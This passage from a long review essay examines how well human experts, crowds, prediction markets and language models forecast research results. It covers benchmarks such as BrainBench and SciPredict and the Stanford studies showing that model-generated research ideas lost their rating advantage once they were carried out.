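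Halving every forecast doesn't change their order, so it doesn't help a team that only wants to know which of two ideas is better. The order can change when some forecasts are noisier than others. Suppose only three people have forecast a third programme, and their average is 0.50 with a noise of 0.20. Then w falls to one fifth and the estimate is 0.16, which is below the 0.20 for the programme with the raw forecast of 0.40. A supervisor who ranks ideas by their raw forecasts will tend to favour those with few or unreliable forecasts, because noise pushes some of them to the top.

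Weighting forecasters by their accuracy can make a combined forecast more accurate. Suppose two unbiased forecasters make independent errors, with standard deviations of 0.10 for the better one and 0.20 for the other. The error of a simple average has a standard deviation of 0.11, which is worse than using the better forecaster alone. The best weights are inversely proportional to the squared standard deviations, so the better forecaster gets four fifths of the weight, and the combined standard deviation falls to 0.09. The gain is smaller if the two make the same mistakes. It also depends on knowing how accurate each of them is, and a short record isn't enough to estimate that reliably.

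DellaVigna and Vivalt use the improved forecasts to raise statistical power, the probability that a trial will detect an effect that exists. A trial with two equal groups needs about 15.7/d² people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. A team that uses the raw forecast of 0.40 will recruit 98 people per group. If the true effect is 0.20, the trial will have only a 29% chance of detecting it. A team that uses the shrunken forecast of 0.20 will recruit 392 people per group.

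Researchers can also raise power without a larger sample by dropping treatments that are forecast to be weak. With 600 people divided among three programmes and a control group, a trial has a 41% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 in any one programme. If it tests a single programme, with 300 people in each group, the chance rises to 69%. But the team then learns nothing about the other two programmes, and it will miss a better one if the forecasts favoured the wrong programme.

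### Picking the better of two policies

*Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) directly examines whether people would choose the right policy by relying on forecasts. Its meta-analysis covers 104 papers since 2015, with more than 3,000 outcomes and 41,000 forecasters. It includes only human forecasts that a study's own authors collected or helped to collect. The evidence isn't independent of DellaVigna and Vivalt's, since 24 of the studies recruited forecasters through the same platform.

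Evans and colleagues took pairs of policies that researchers had tested on the same outcome, and checked how often the forecasts favoured the one with the larger effect. They tried six ways of combining the forecasts:

- the mean
- the median
- the highest forecast
- the lowest forecast
- the share of forecasters who prefer each policy
- the mean divided by the standard deviation, which favours policies that forecasters agree about

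The choice of method can change which option ranks first. Suppose five people forecast gains of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 13 points from sending a letter and, in the same order, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 2 points from a home visit. The letter has the higher mean, 4 against 3, and the higher maximum, but the home visit ranks first by the other four methods. Evans and colleagues found that some of the methods did better than random guessing, a modest result for groups of forecasters.

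In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Nicholas Otis reported more encouraging results from seven large randomised experiments in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. The experiments tested policies such as psychotherapy, soft-skills training and giving people information, and 863 academics forecast the effects. 65% of individual experts identified the better of two policies, while the average forecast of 30 experts did so 86% of the time.

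Under the normal model from earlier, an accuracy of 65% corresponds to a correlation of 0.45 between one expert's forecasts and the results. If experts shared no mistakes, averaging 30 experts' forecasts would raise the correlation to 0.94 and the accuracy to 89%. The actual accuracy was close to this, at 86%, which suggests that most of the individual experts' errors in comparing these policies were noise particular to each expert. This case is favourable to averaging, but there were only seven experiments, and large trials measure effects precisely, which makes it easier for a good forecast to score well.

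Averaging can't help when nearly everyone misses the same pattern. Evans and colleagues give the example of *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), an experiment in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets to strangers and recorded how many people tried to return them. Economists forecast the return rates:

| Money in the wallet | Economists' forecast | Actual return rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% |
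| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

The economists' forecast for the fullest wallet was exactly right, but they expected money to make almost no difference to the return rate, or to lower it slightly. People actually returned wallets more often the more money they contained. Shrinking the forecast effect doesn't help here either. The economists predicted that $94 would lower the return rate by 3 percentage points. Halving that gives a fall of 1.5 points, but the money raised the rate by 27.

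Evans and colleagues also found that results differed significantly from the average forecast more often than from zero, the usual benchmark. This could mean that the studies were informative, since they often contradicted what forecasters expected. But it is discouraging for anyone who wants to use forecasts in place of results, because for many outcomes "no effect" was harder to reject than the average forecast.

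### Markets on whether findings will replicate

Some researchers collect forecasts by letting people bet. In a replication market, participants trade contracts that pay $1 if a repeat of a published study finds a statistically significant effect in the original direction, and nothing otherwise. Each participant starts with $50 to $100, and every contract starts at 50 cents. Someone who thinks a study has a 70% chance of replicating expects to gain 20 cents by buying a contract at that price. An automated market maker raises the price a little with each purchase and lowers it with each sale, so this trader has a reason to keep buying until the price reaches about 70 cents. People who expect a failure can bet against the study by selling contracts they don't own. If traders don't mind risk, the final price roughly equals the group's estimate of the chance that the study will replicate.

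Across the replication studies in the meta-analysis, market prices had a correlation of 0.54 with whether a finding replicated, compared with 0.47 for the average survey answer. Markets may do better because confident traders can bet more and everyone can learn from the price, whereas a survey average counts every answer equally. But the gap is small, and surveys are easier to run. Both methods leave most of the variation in outcomes unexplained, with an R-squared of 0.29 for markets and 0.22 for surveys.

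People predicting a replication can also use the original study's effect, sample size and p-value, which they wouldn't have for a new idea. A weak p-value is a useful warning even to someone who knows nothing about the subject. The market's contracts can pay out only if someone runs the replication. If a team used a market to choose between two ideas and ran only one, nobody could settle the bets on the other. The organisers would have to return the money, so traders would have less reason to think carefully about ideas they expected the team to reject.

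### Which studies, and which forecasters

Researchers choose whether to post a study on the platform, so the 100 projects aren't a random sample of social science. Evans and colleagues warn that researchers may have strategic reasons for commissioning forecasts. A finding that contradicts the experts is easier to publish as a discovery, so researchers have more reason to collect forecasts when they expect the experts to be wrong. If many researchers think this way, forecasters will seem less accurate on the platform than they would on ordinary studies.

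The Social Science Prediction Platform has tried to attract a wider range of projects. According to its newsletters, it arranged for the *Journal of Development Economics* to encourage forecasts for studies the journal accepts before their results exist. Two research foundations agreed to invite their grant holders to post surveys, and the platform offered prizes of up to $10,000 for good uses of forecasts. These measures reach authors who might not have thought of collecting forecasts, but posting is still voluntary.

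Results are missing for a third of the projects. Some studies take years, so missing results aren't necessarily being hidden. But if disappointing studies take longer to report, the true overestimate is larger than the one measured in the 66 finished projects. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found that null results were not especially likely to go missing, which is some reassurance, although their hypotheses came from studies registered between 2015 and 2017, before the platform existed.

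The forecasters also select themselves. Most heard about the platform and had time for a survey, and they choose which surveys to take. Comparisons between academics and non-academics may therefore partly reflect who volunteers from each group. A hired panel of ordinary researchers who are required to forecast every project might not do as well as the platform's volunteers.

The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, which the platform is helping to organise, is due to open in December 2026 and should avoid some of these problems. Entrants will use language models or any other method to forecast the results of a set of unfinished trials from the researchers' written plans, and the organisers will score the forecasts as results arrive. The published timetable indicates that entrants must forecast the full set, which would prevent them from choosing only the studies that interest them. But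 detailed plans may make forecasting easier, as Vivalt found that language models tended to predict studies with longer descriptions more accurately.

Neither the platform nor the tournament can include ideas that researchers rejected before planning a study. This could make forecasters look worse than they are, because they may be good at recognising hopeless ideas but poor at ranking promising ones. It could also hide a more serious fault, since some rejected ideas would have worked and forecasters with the same training as the researchers would probably have rejected them too. To find out how often forecasters reject ideas that would work, a supervisor would have to run some of the ideas they expect to fail.

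## Untrained language models against experts in other sciences

A supervisor who wants a forecast for every candidate idea, including those people would reject, needs far more forecasts than volunteers can supply. Language models can produce them cheaply. Several research groups have tested general-purpose models, not trained to forecast experiments, on results from the social and natural sciences, usually comparing them with human forecasters.

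### Simulating the people in a survey

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) gathered 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. In a typical experiment, some participants read a message, others read a different one or none, and everyone then answers the same questions.

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 simulate the participants' answers rather than state the effect of a message directly. According to taz's *Der berechenbare Mensch*, a newspaper report on the study, each prompt described a fictional person's age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook, along with the study's design and answer scales. GPT-4 estimated how that person would respond. The forecast effect is the difference between the average simulated answers in two conditions. If simulated readers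 of a message average 3.4 on a five-point scale and simulated non-readers average 3.0, the forecast effect is 0.4.

Across 476 effects, these forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, July 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In it, GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, a demanding comparison because pooling removes much of the noise in individual forecasts.

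Some of the results could have been in GPT-4's training data, but the correlation stayed high for the many studies that nobody had published or posted by its knowledge cut-off.

The forecast effect sizes were much less accurate. In a commentary on the *Nature* article, the economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice their real size. Human forecasters made the same mistake, so the advice to halve their forecasts would also apply to GPT-4's.

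Under the normal model from earlier, a correlation of 0.85 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 82%. This probably overstates how accurately GPT-4 would compare a supervisor's options, which share a goal. The effects come from 70 experiments on different subjects, and GPT-4's correlation may come partly from predicting which subjects people are easily swayed on. Megastudies, large experiments that test many interventions against the same outcome, are closer to the supervisor's problem. On 15 megastudies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled experts.

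Bickley also reports that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones gave more accurate predictions than either did alone, so their errors must partly differ.

Other tests in the behavioural sciences gave similar results, with some caveats. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, and the average of 119 experts' forecasts had a correlation of 0.87. The correlation for GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, was only 0.07, so one model's accuracy can be a poor guide to the next model's.

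*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) covers experiments on real-world behaviour rather than surveys. Its predictions were about 78% accurate over 276 experiments, according to *The AI interviewer*, which reviews this literature. The review also describes a test in which GPT-4 simulated the participants of 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. This weakness could matter for research ideas that help only under certain conditions.

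### Picking the real neuroscience abstract

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench, which doesn't require the model to state a forecast at all. It works as follows:

1. A neuroscientist takes a recent abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and writes a second version in which the study's result is substantially different but the text still makes sense.
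2. The language model processes both versions, and the testers calculate its perplexity on each. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model. It equals exp(−L), where L is the average log probability that the model gave to each successive word or word fragment.
3. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice, and the size of the difference counts as its confidence.

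A model that gave every word a probability of one fifth would have a perplexity of 5. If the real abstract scores 5 and the altered one 5.2, the model has chosen correctly, but with little confidence.

On 200 such pairs, 15 models averaged 81.4% and the 171 neuroscientists who took the test averaged 63.4%. Counting only answers in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item raised the neuroscientists' average to 66.2%. Small models, with seven billion parameters, did about as well as larger ones, and a model that Luo and colleagues tuned further on neuroscience papers did better still. Both the models and the experts were right more often when they were more confident.

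Luo and colleagues tested whether the models were forecasting results or just picking the more coherent text, since one of the two abstracts had been edited and editing can leave traces. When they showed the models only the sentences that contained the altered results, accuracy fell sharply, so awkward wording in those sentences can't explain most of the score. Accuracy also fell when they replaced the surrounding sentences with ones from other abstracts in the same subfield, so the models were using details of the particular study.

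They also looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts. One check compares a model's perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, since a passage that compresses badly but that the model predicts well has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but BrainBench did not. The check is weak for scientific papers because it barely separated passages known to be in some models' training data from passages that were not. More convincing evidence against memorisation is that models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, and that a model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, with no overlap with the test, still beat the experts.

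None of these checks removes the subtler hints that come from writing an abstract with hindsight. Scientists write their abstracts after they know the results, and they choose background sentences that lead up to the finding. A model that relied on these hints would do worse without the introduction, just as a model that was really forecasting would do worse without the methods. To tell the two apart, testers would have to show the model a plan that the scientists wrote before the experiment. The human experts saw the same hints, but a model may be better at using them.

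*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on backwards text also did very well on BrainBench, which makes it even harder to say what the score measures. The models may have learned which results tend to follow which methods, or which phrases tend to appear together, and either would raise their scores.

The models tended to find the same items difficult. The average correlation in item difficulty was 0.75 between two models, but only 0.15 between a model and the human experts. Because the models share many of their mistakes, averaging predictions from several models would help less than adding predictions from a few people.

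### Predicting results in physics, biology and chemistry

Models did much worse on *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a test that gives fewer hints. It has 405 questions about experiments from papers that appeared after 31 March 2025. Specialists described each experiment's set-up and measurements without revealing the result, then asked what happened. The work took 7,380 hours and cost $336,000, or about $830 per question.

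About 40% of the questions are multiple choice. Another 32% ask for a written answer, which a language model marks against an expert's criteria, and 28% ask for a number, which must fall within a range set by the experts. The 15 models, which had no web access, scored between 14% and 26%. Sehwag and colleagues matched human experts to questions in their own subfields, and the experts scored about 20%. Assuming three or four options and one right answer, someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and got everything else wrong would score 10% to 13%, only slightly below the weakest models.

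More importantly, the experts were better than the models at judging which of their answers to trust. Both rated each question from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was to answer without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence didn't predict their accuracy any better.

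Experts could therefore forecast some experiments well and could tell which ones. These made up at most a quarter of the questions, since accuracy was 80% in the top category and 20% overall. The models also did better on the questions that the experts rated feasible. A laboratory could have experts pick out the predictable experiments and models forecast their results, but an expert would then have to assess every question.

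Background facts selected by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average. Part of the gain came from repeating facts that a model had demonstrably already learned. Most models did worse with background notes they had written themselves than with no notes, apparently because the notes were often irrelevant or misleading.

### Forecasting which advances will appear, and when

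Sehwag and colleagues had models predict what an experiment would find. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked them whether an advance would happen, by what method and when. Their benchmark, CUSP, has 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. They tested six models, the newest being OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

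Asked which of four methods was behind an advance made after its knowledge cut-off, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time. When models had to propose a method themselves, their proposals were often feasible but seldom matched what the scientists had done. GPT-5.4 scored highest for matching, at 3.3 out of 10.

On yes/no questions about whether an advance would happen by a certain date, all six models had accuracy close to 50%. They were also overconfident, and their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 16 to 31 percentage points on average. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 were well calibrated, with gaps of two or three points, while the other four models had gaps of at least 20.

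The yes/no scores measure the ability to forecast experiments less well than they seem to. One question asks whether anyone will show by December 2025 that certain opioid compounds strengthen pain relief in mice without further side effects. GPT-5.4 answered no, partly because such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then. That reason is sensible, but it is more about what scientists will study and publish than about how the mice will respond. GPT-5.4 also scored about 50% on events from before its cut-off, so even papers that could have been in its training data didn't help it with this kind of question.

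The models also predicted that advances would come later than they did. The median error ranged from four months for Meta's LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues interpret this as undue caution about scientific progress, but the choice of events must explain some of it, because the test included only events that had happened by March 2026. If ten laboratories are working toward similar results and only one succeeds by then, the test includes only that one, and a forecaster who gave a reasonable date for all ten will seem to have predicted too late a date.

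A question about the future avoids this problem. In April 2026, when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI systems that operate computers, was 79.6%, Wu and colleagues asked models when it would reach 83%. It reached 83% in May, earlier than every model had predicted. This is only one example, but it suggests that the caution is partly real.

People did better than GPT-4o on questions about 100 advances in AI when both had the same background material. They scored 73% against 52.5% on yes/no questions and 67% against 40% on multiple choice. However, they answered after many of the events had taken place. Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised, but some may have half-remembered the news. GPT-4o was also far from the strongest model in the study.

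### Why one test gives 80% and another 20%

The scores are hard to compare because guessing alone earns very different amounts:

| Test | What the forecaster does | Score from guessing | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBench | Picks the real abstract from two | 50% | 81% on average | 63% |
| SciPredict | Picks an option, writes an answer or gives a number | about 10–13% | 14–26% | about 20% |
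| CUSP, multiple choice | Picks one method from four | 25% | 43–79% | 67% (AI questions only) |
| CUSP, yes/no | Says whether an advance will happen | 50% | 45–53% | 73% (AI questions only) |

Even without guessing, the same forecasts can score about 80% on ordering pairs of results and about 20% on predicting their values. Suppose the results of a set of experiments have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a forecaster puts 81% of random pairs in the right order. Under the normal model, the forecasts have a correlation of 0.83 with the results, and their errors have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. If a forecast must be within 1.5 points of the result to count as correct, the forecaster will be right 21% of the time.

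Multiple-choice questions only require a model to recognise the right answer. Sehwag and colleagues measured the effect of this format by removing the options from their questions and asking for an answer in words. Accuracy on the same experiments fell for essentially every model.

The tests also differ in how much they reveal about the result. BrainBench uses abstracts that scientists wrote with the result in mind, while SciPredict's specialists tried to remove anything that revealed it. The difficulty of the experiments matters at least as much. In SciPredict, experts' accuracy ranged from 5% to 80% depending on how predictable they thought the experiment was, so average accuracy depends heavily on how many predictable experiments a test includes.

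Random guessing between two research ideas is right half the time, as it is on BrainBench, so a forecaster's score will tend to look high. But both ideas are real proposals, written by people who didn't know how either would turn out.

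## Highly rated ideas after someone carries them out

In two studies published a year apart, researchers at Stanford University tested how well experts judge real research proposals. In the first, experts rated written ideas, some from people and some from a language model. In the second, the researchers paid other experts to carry out a sample of those ideas. Reviewers preferred the model's ideas as proposals, but the preference disappeared once they could see results. The researchers use the term "ideation-execution gap" for the difference between an idea's rating as a proposal and its rating after someone has carried it out.

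### Rating the proposals

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 natural-language processing researchers. Forty-nine wrote one idea each, and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing where they came from (24 did both). Writers had ten days and received $300, plus $1,000 for each of the five best-rated ideas. Every idea had to be a prompting method, a better way of instructing a language model without retraining it, because such projects take few resources to carry out.

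The competing ideas came from a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each topic, the program looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas and discarded near-duplicates, leaving about 200. It then ranked these in a tournament of paired comparisons. Reviewers saw two sets of 49 ideas, one taken from the program's top-ranked ideas and one that Si picked by hand from its output. Seventeen ideas were in both sets.

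Si and colleagues tried to remove every difference between the two sources except the ideas themselves:

- **Topic.** Each writer chose one of seven topics, such as coding, factuality or social bias, and the program supplied an idea on the same topic.
- **Format.** People and program filled in the same template, from the problem and the proposed method to a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan.
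- **Style.** A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and Si checked that the human ones kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the two sources apart were right 50% of the time.

The controls didn't cover length. The model's top-ranked proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902.

Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 10. The table gives the averages over the 49 ideas in each set.

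| | Human ideas | Model ideas, top-ranked | Model ideas, picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

Si and colleagues first tested these differences by counting each of the 298 reviews separately. They then averaged the reviews of each idea, since reviews of the same idea aren't independent. Finally, they compared the scores each reviewer gave to human and model ideas, in case some reviewers were more lenient. The model's ideas scored higher on novelty by a statistically significant margin in all three tests. Their leads in excitement and overall score depended on the test and the set, and the small differences in feasibility and effectiveness could be due to chance.

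The human writers did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea just above the middle of those they had worked on.

Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with those for feasibility (0.10). One reviewer wrote of a human's idea, "I don't think this will be a groundbreaking finding, but it will probably work."

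The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at two machine-learning conferences agreed 66% and 72% of the time.

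Language models judged the proposals even less reliably. The program's own ranker agreed with the reviewers 53% of the time. In an earlier check, it had been given pairs of conference submissions rewritten as proposals and had picked the accepted one 71% of the time. The tasks differ, but the earlier one was probably easier because, as with BrainBench, its "proposals" came from finished papers, whose authors already knew what had worked.

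### Carrying out the ideas

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 66 researchers, called executors, to carry out ideas from the first stage, and 43 finished. Each executor chose preferred topics and received a random idea from them, without learning whether a person or a model had produced it. Executors had three months and earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. They spent 103 hours on average and submitted their code and a short paper of at least four pages.

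The finished projects covered 19 human ideas and 24 model ideas. A new group of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source, wrote 181 reviews, or four to five per project. These are the average scores of the same 43 ideas before and after:

| | Human, before | Human, after | Change | Model, before | Model, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
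| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The model ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.025 after correction for multiple tests.

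The figures don't establish that the model's ideas were worse than the human ones. On effectiveness, the model ideas' scores fell 1.83 points more than the human ideas' scores, turning a 1.17-point lead into a 0.66-point deficit. With each idea counted once, none of the four final deficits is statistically significant. For effectiveness, the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a human lead of about 1.7 points to a model lead of about 0.4.

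When Si and colleagues counted each review separately, human ideas scored significantly higher than the model's on excitement, effectiveness and overall score. But four poor reviews of one paper are mostly evidence about one idea, so this test makes the result look more certain than it is. They concluded that the study was too small to confirm their hypothesis, set in advance, that human and model ideas would score differently after execution. The study does show that reviewers had given the model's proposals a lead of about one point that the finished projects didn't justify.

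The ratings also poorly predicted which ideas from the same source would turn out best. The correlation between an idea's overall score as a proposal and its score as a paper was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for model ideas. Under the normal model used earlier, these correspond to pairwise accuracies of 55% and 47%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. For excitement scores, the correlation among model ideas was −0.32, meaning that proposals rated more exciting tended to receive lower excitement scores as papers.

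With so few ideas, all of these correlations are imprecise. The correlation for human ideas could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to nearly 0.6, and the top of that range would mean an accuracy of 69%. Noise in the ratings also pulls the correlations towards zero. If two halves of a panel barely agree about the same proposal, neither half can predict much about the finished paper. But averages over many ideas are much less noisy, so disagreement between reviewers can't explain why the model's ideas lost their average lead. Wen and colleagues later tested their trained forecaster on projects from this study.

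### What a proposal can't show

One of the model's ideas, "Differential Confidence Mapping", was meant to correct overconfidence in language models. It starts from the sensible observation that a model with poor confidence figures can probably still tell that its answer about the capital of France is more reliable than its answer about France's third-largest city. The proposal was to collect many such comparisons, build a map of the model's relative confidence, and use it to adjust the model's confidence in new answers. Reviewers gave the idea 6.0 for novelty, 5.0 for expected effectiveness and 5.3 overall.

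The executor built the map and tested it on OpenAI's GPT-4o against two simpler methods, one of which just rescales the model's stated confidence. At its best setting, the map matched rescaling on accuracy (81.4%) and, to three decimal places, on the squared error of its probabilities. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.6 percentage points with the map and 0.4 with rescaling. The map did better only on a measure of how accurate the model is when it may skip the questions it is least sure of, scoring 0.8 against 0.5 for rescaling. A small change to one setting cut the map's score to 0.6.

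The paper's formulas suggest why the map made so little difference. The method subtracts a correction from the model's stated confidence,

correction = exp(−α × distance)

where the distance is from the new question to the nearest point on the map. The executor tuned α on separate data and found that values of 1,000 and 1,100 worked best. With α at 1,100, the correction at a distance of just 0.01 is less than 0.0001. Unless a new question lands almost exactly on an old one, the map therefore changes nothing. What remains is the model's original confidence, which the method then rescales in much the same way as the simple baseline.

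The second group of reviewers gave the project 2.3 for effectiveness and 2.3 overall, but 6.3 for novelty, slightly more than before. A reviewer of the proposal could follow the reasoning but couldn't know that simple rescaling would leave so little for the map to correct. The fall in ratings was unusually large. Si and colleagues chose eight projects at random to print in full, and this one scored lowest of the eight.

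Many reviewers in the first stage in effect assumed that ideas would work when scoring them. One wrote of another model-generated idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". This reviewer judged how valuable the project would be if it succeeded, but forecasting its value also requires estimating its chance of success.

### Other explanations for the gap

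Executors sometimes had to change the plans, which could also produce a gap if the changes damaged the model's ideas. Si and colleagues let them alter experimental details but not the proposed method, and reviewed each change. They stopped one project because the idea was so vague that the executor had to invent the method. Finished projects averaged 2.9 changes for human ideas and 3.1 for model ideas. Model ideas more often needed different datasets or measures of success, and one called for a dataset that didn't exist. With human ideas, executors more often had to fill in the exact wording of prompts.

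In six of the model's ideas, and none of the human ideas, executors replaced the proposed evaluation by people, such as native speakers or cultural experts, with automatic scoring to save time and money. The plan to use native speakers was a major reason one of these proposals scored high on excitement, and a reviewer of the resulting paper complained that nobody had checked the outputs by hand. The gap is just as large without these six ideas, with the model ideas' overall score falling 1.38 points more than the human ideas' score, compared with 1.35 points for the full set.

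#### Regression to the mean

Every rating contains some luck, so ideas chosen for their high ratings will tend to score lower when someone rates them again. If Si and colleagues had executed only the top-rated proposals, scores would have fallen for this reason alone. They assigned ideas at random within topics, so neither the model's ideas nor the human ideas should have had an advantage on average. By chance, though, the executed model ideas had higher first-stage ratings than the model's ideas as a whole, while the executed human ideas were slightly below the average for all human ideas on three of the four measures.

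An upper limit on this effect comes from treating the imbalance as pure luck and measuring each group's fall from the average of all ideas from the same source. The model's figures below are ranges because there were two sets of model ideas.

| | All model ideas | Executed model ideas | All human ideas | Executed human ideas | Model's extra fall, as reported | Model's extra fall, from group averages |
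|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.62–5.78 | 5.78 | 4.86 | 4.91 | 1.04 | 0.93–1.09 |
| Excitement | 5.18–5.45 | 5.65 | 4.56 | 4.40 | 1.84 | 1.21–1.48 |
| Effectiveness | 5.48–5.57 | 6.00 | 5.10 | 4.83 | 1.83 | 1.04–1.13 |
| Overall | 4.83–5.32 | 5.38 | 4.69 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.70–1.19 |

Regression to the mean could therefore explain about two fifths of the gap in effectiveness and up to half of the gap in overall score, but little or none of the gap in novelty. It would still leave at least half of the gap unexplained on every measure.

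The program had also selected ideas by submitting the ones it ranked highest. Luck in that ranking can't have raised the first-stage ratings, because the reviewers scored the ideas afresh. A bias shared by the ranker and the reviewers could have raised them, such as favouring technical-sounding names. This effect was probably small, since the ranker agreed with the reviewers only 53% of the time.

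#### Different questions for the reviewers

Reviewers of proposals guessed how effective a method would be, while reviewers of papers could look at the results. Paper reviewers also rated soundness instead of feasibility, and were told to treat the project as a short conference paper. If the only change were a stricter review form, scores for AI and human ideas would have fallen by similar amounts. A stricter form may explain why the human ideas' overall score fell by 0.63, but their other three scores hardly moved.

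Reviewers seem to have given effectiveness about the same weight in both stages, since its correlation with the overall score was 0.64 for proposals and 0.65 for papers. But the two groups differed in how effective they thought the model's ideas were. Those who reviewed papers may also have cared about different things, since they discussed baselines, missing analyses and computing costs far more in their written comments than the first group had. The scores suggest a smaller change in priorities than the comments do.

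A closer look at the experiments could still lower the ratings of the model's ideas more than those of human ideas, because more of the weaknesses in the model's ideas may be in the details. In the first stage, reviewers had already criticized the model's proposals for unsuitable datasets, missing comparisons and vague steps. The change of questions would then partly explain the difference, but only by exposing faults the ideas already had.

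#### The executors and their effort

Executors spent an average of 94 hours on model ideas and 113 on human ones. Less care with the model ideas would probably have led to worse code or papers that strayed from the plan, but reviewers saw no sign of either. Code quality averaged 3.58 out of 5 for both groups, and faithfulness to the original idea was 6.4 out of 10 for model ideas and 6.5 for human ones. The people who executed model ideas also knew their topics slightly better and had more citations.

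Model ideas scored lower on soundness than human ones (4.7 versus 5.4), which could be due to hastier experiments or worse plans. The hours spent are also ambiguous, because someone whose method fails early has less to analyse and may finish sooner. To separate effort from the quality of the idea, several people would have to carry out each idea independently, at about 100 hours each.

Unfinished projects could also have affected the results. Si and colleagues attributed every dropout to personal reasons except one, which they attributed to a vague idea. If some people left because their experiments were going badly, the study is missing some of its worst results, and it is unknown whether those would have come from human or AI ideas.

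#### A small sample of one kind of research

Given the p-values, chance alone is unlikely to explain why ratings fell more for the model ideas than for the human ideas. But the sample is too small to show which source produced the better finished projects, or whether the gap differs between topics. Maths, for instance, had one human idea and one model idea.

All the ideas were also prompting methods. Reviewers of such proposals can judge little besides the argument for why certain instructions should help, whereas a new training method might come with a theory or small-scale results. If that matters, proposal ratings should be more reliable in other kinds of research. But training a large model can go wrong in more ways, which would make ratings less reliable. The study included no other kind of project for comparison, and its results apply to ideas from a 2024 model. Newer models might propose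 ideas that hold up better.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which breaks down the arguments of research papers into graphs, interprets the study as attributing the gap to both the ideas and the people who judged them. The evidence about the judges is stronger. Even if the model's and the humans' proposals were equally good, the judges clearly overrated the model's relative to the humans'. A supervisor who rewarded ideas based on those ratings would have favoured the model's with no benefit.

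### The kinds of ideas that models propose

The overrating may occur because models favour a type of idea that looks good on paper. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared the mix of ideas from people and models on a much larger scale. They took 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. A language model summarised the main idea of each paper and identified four to eight earlier works behind it. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those works and each proposed an idea of its own.

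One of the nine, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, also labelled every idea, including its own, by the gap in knowledge that motivated it and by its type of method. Two of the researchers checked the labels on 150 papers and largely agreed with them. A need to connect separate lines of work motivated 12% of the human ideas, compared with 47% to 64% of each model's ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5% of the human ideas, compared with 23% to 39% of each model's ideas.

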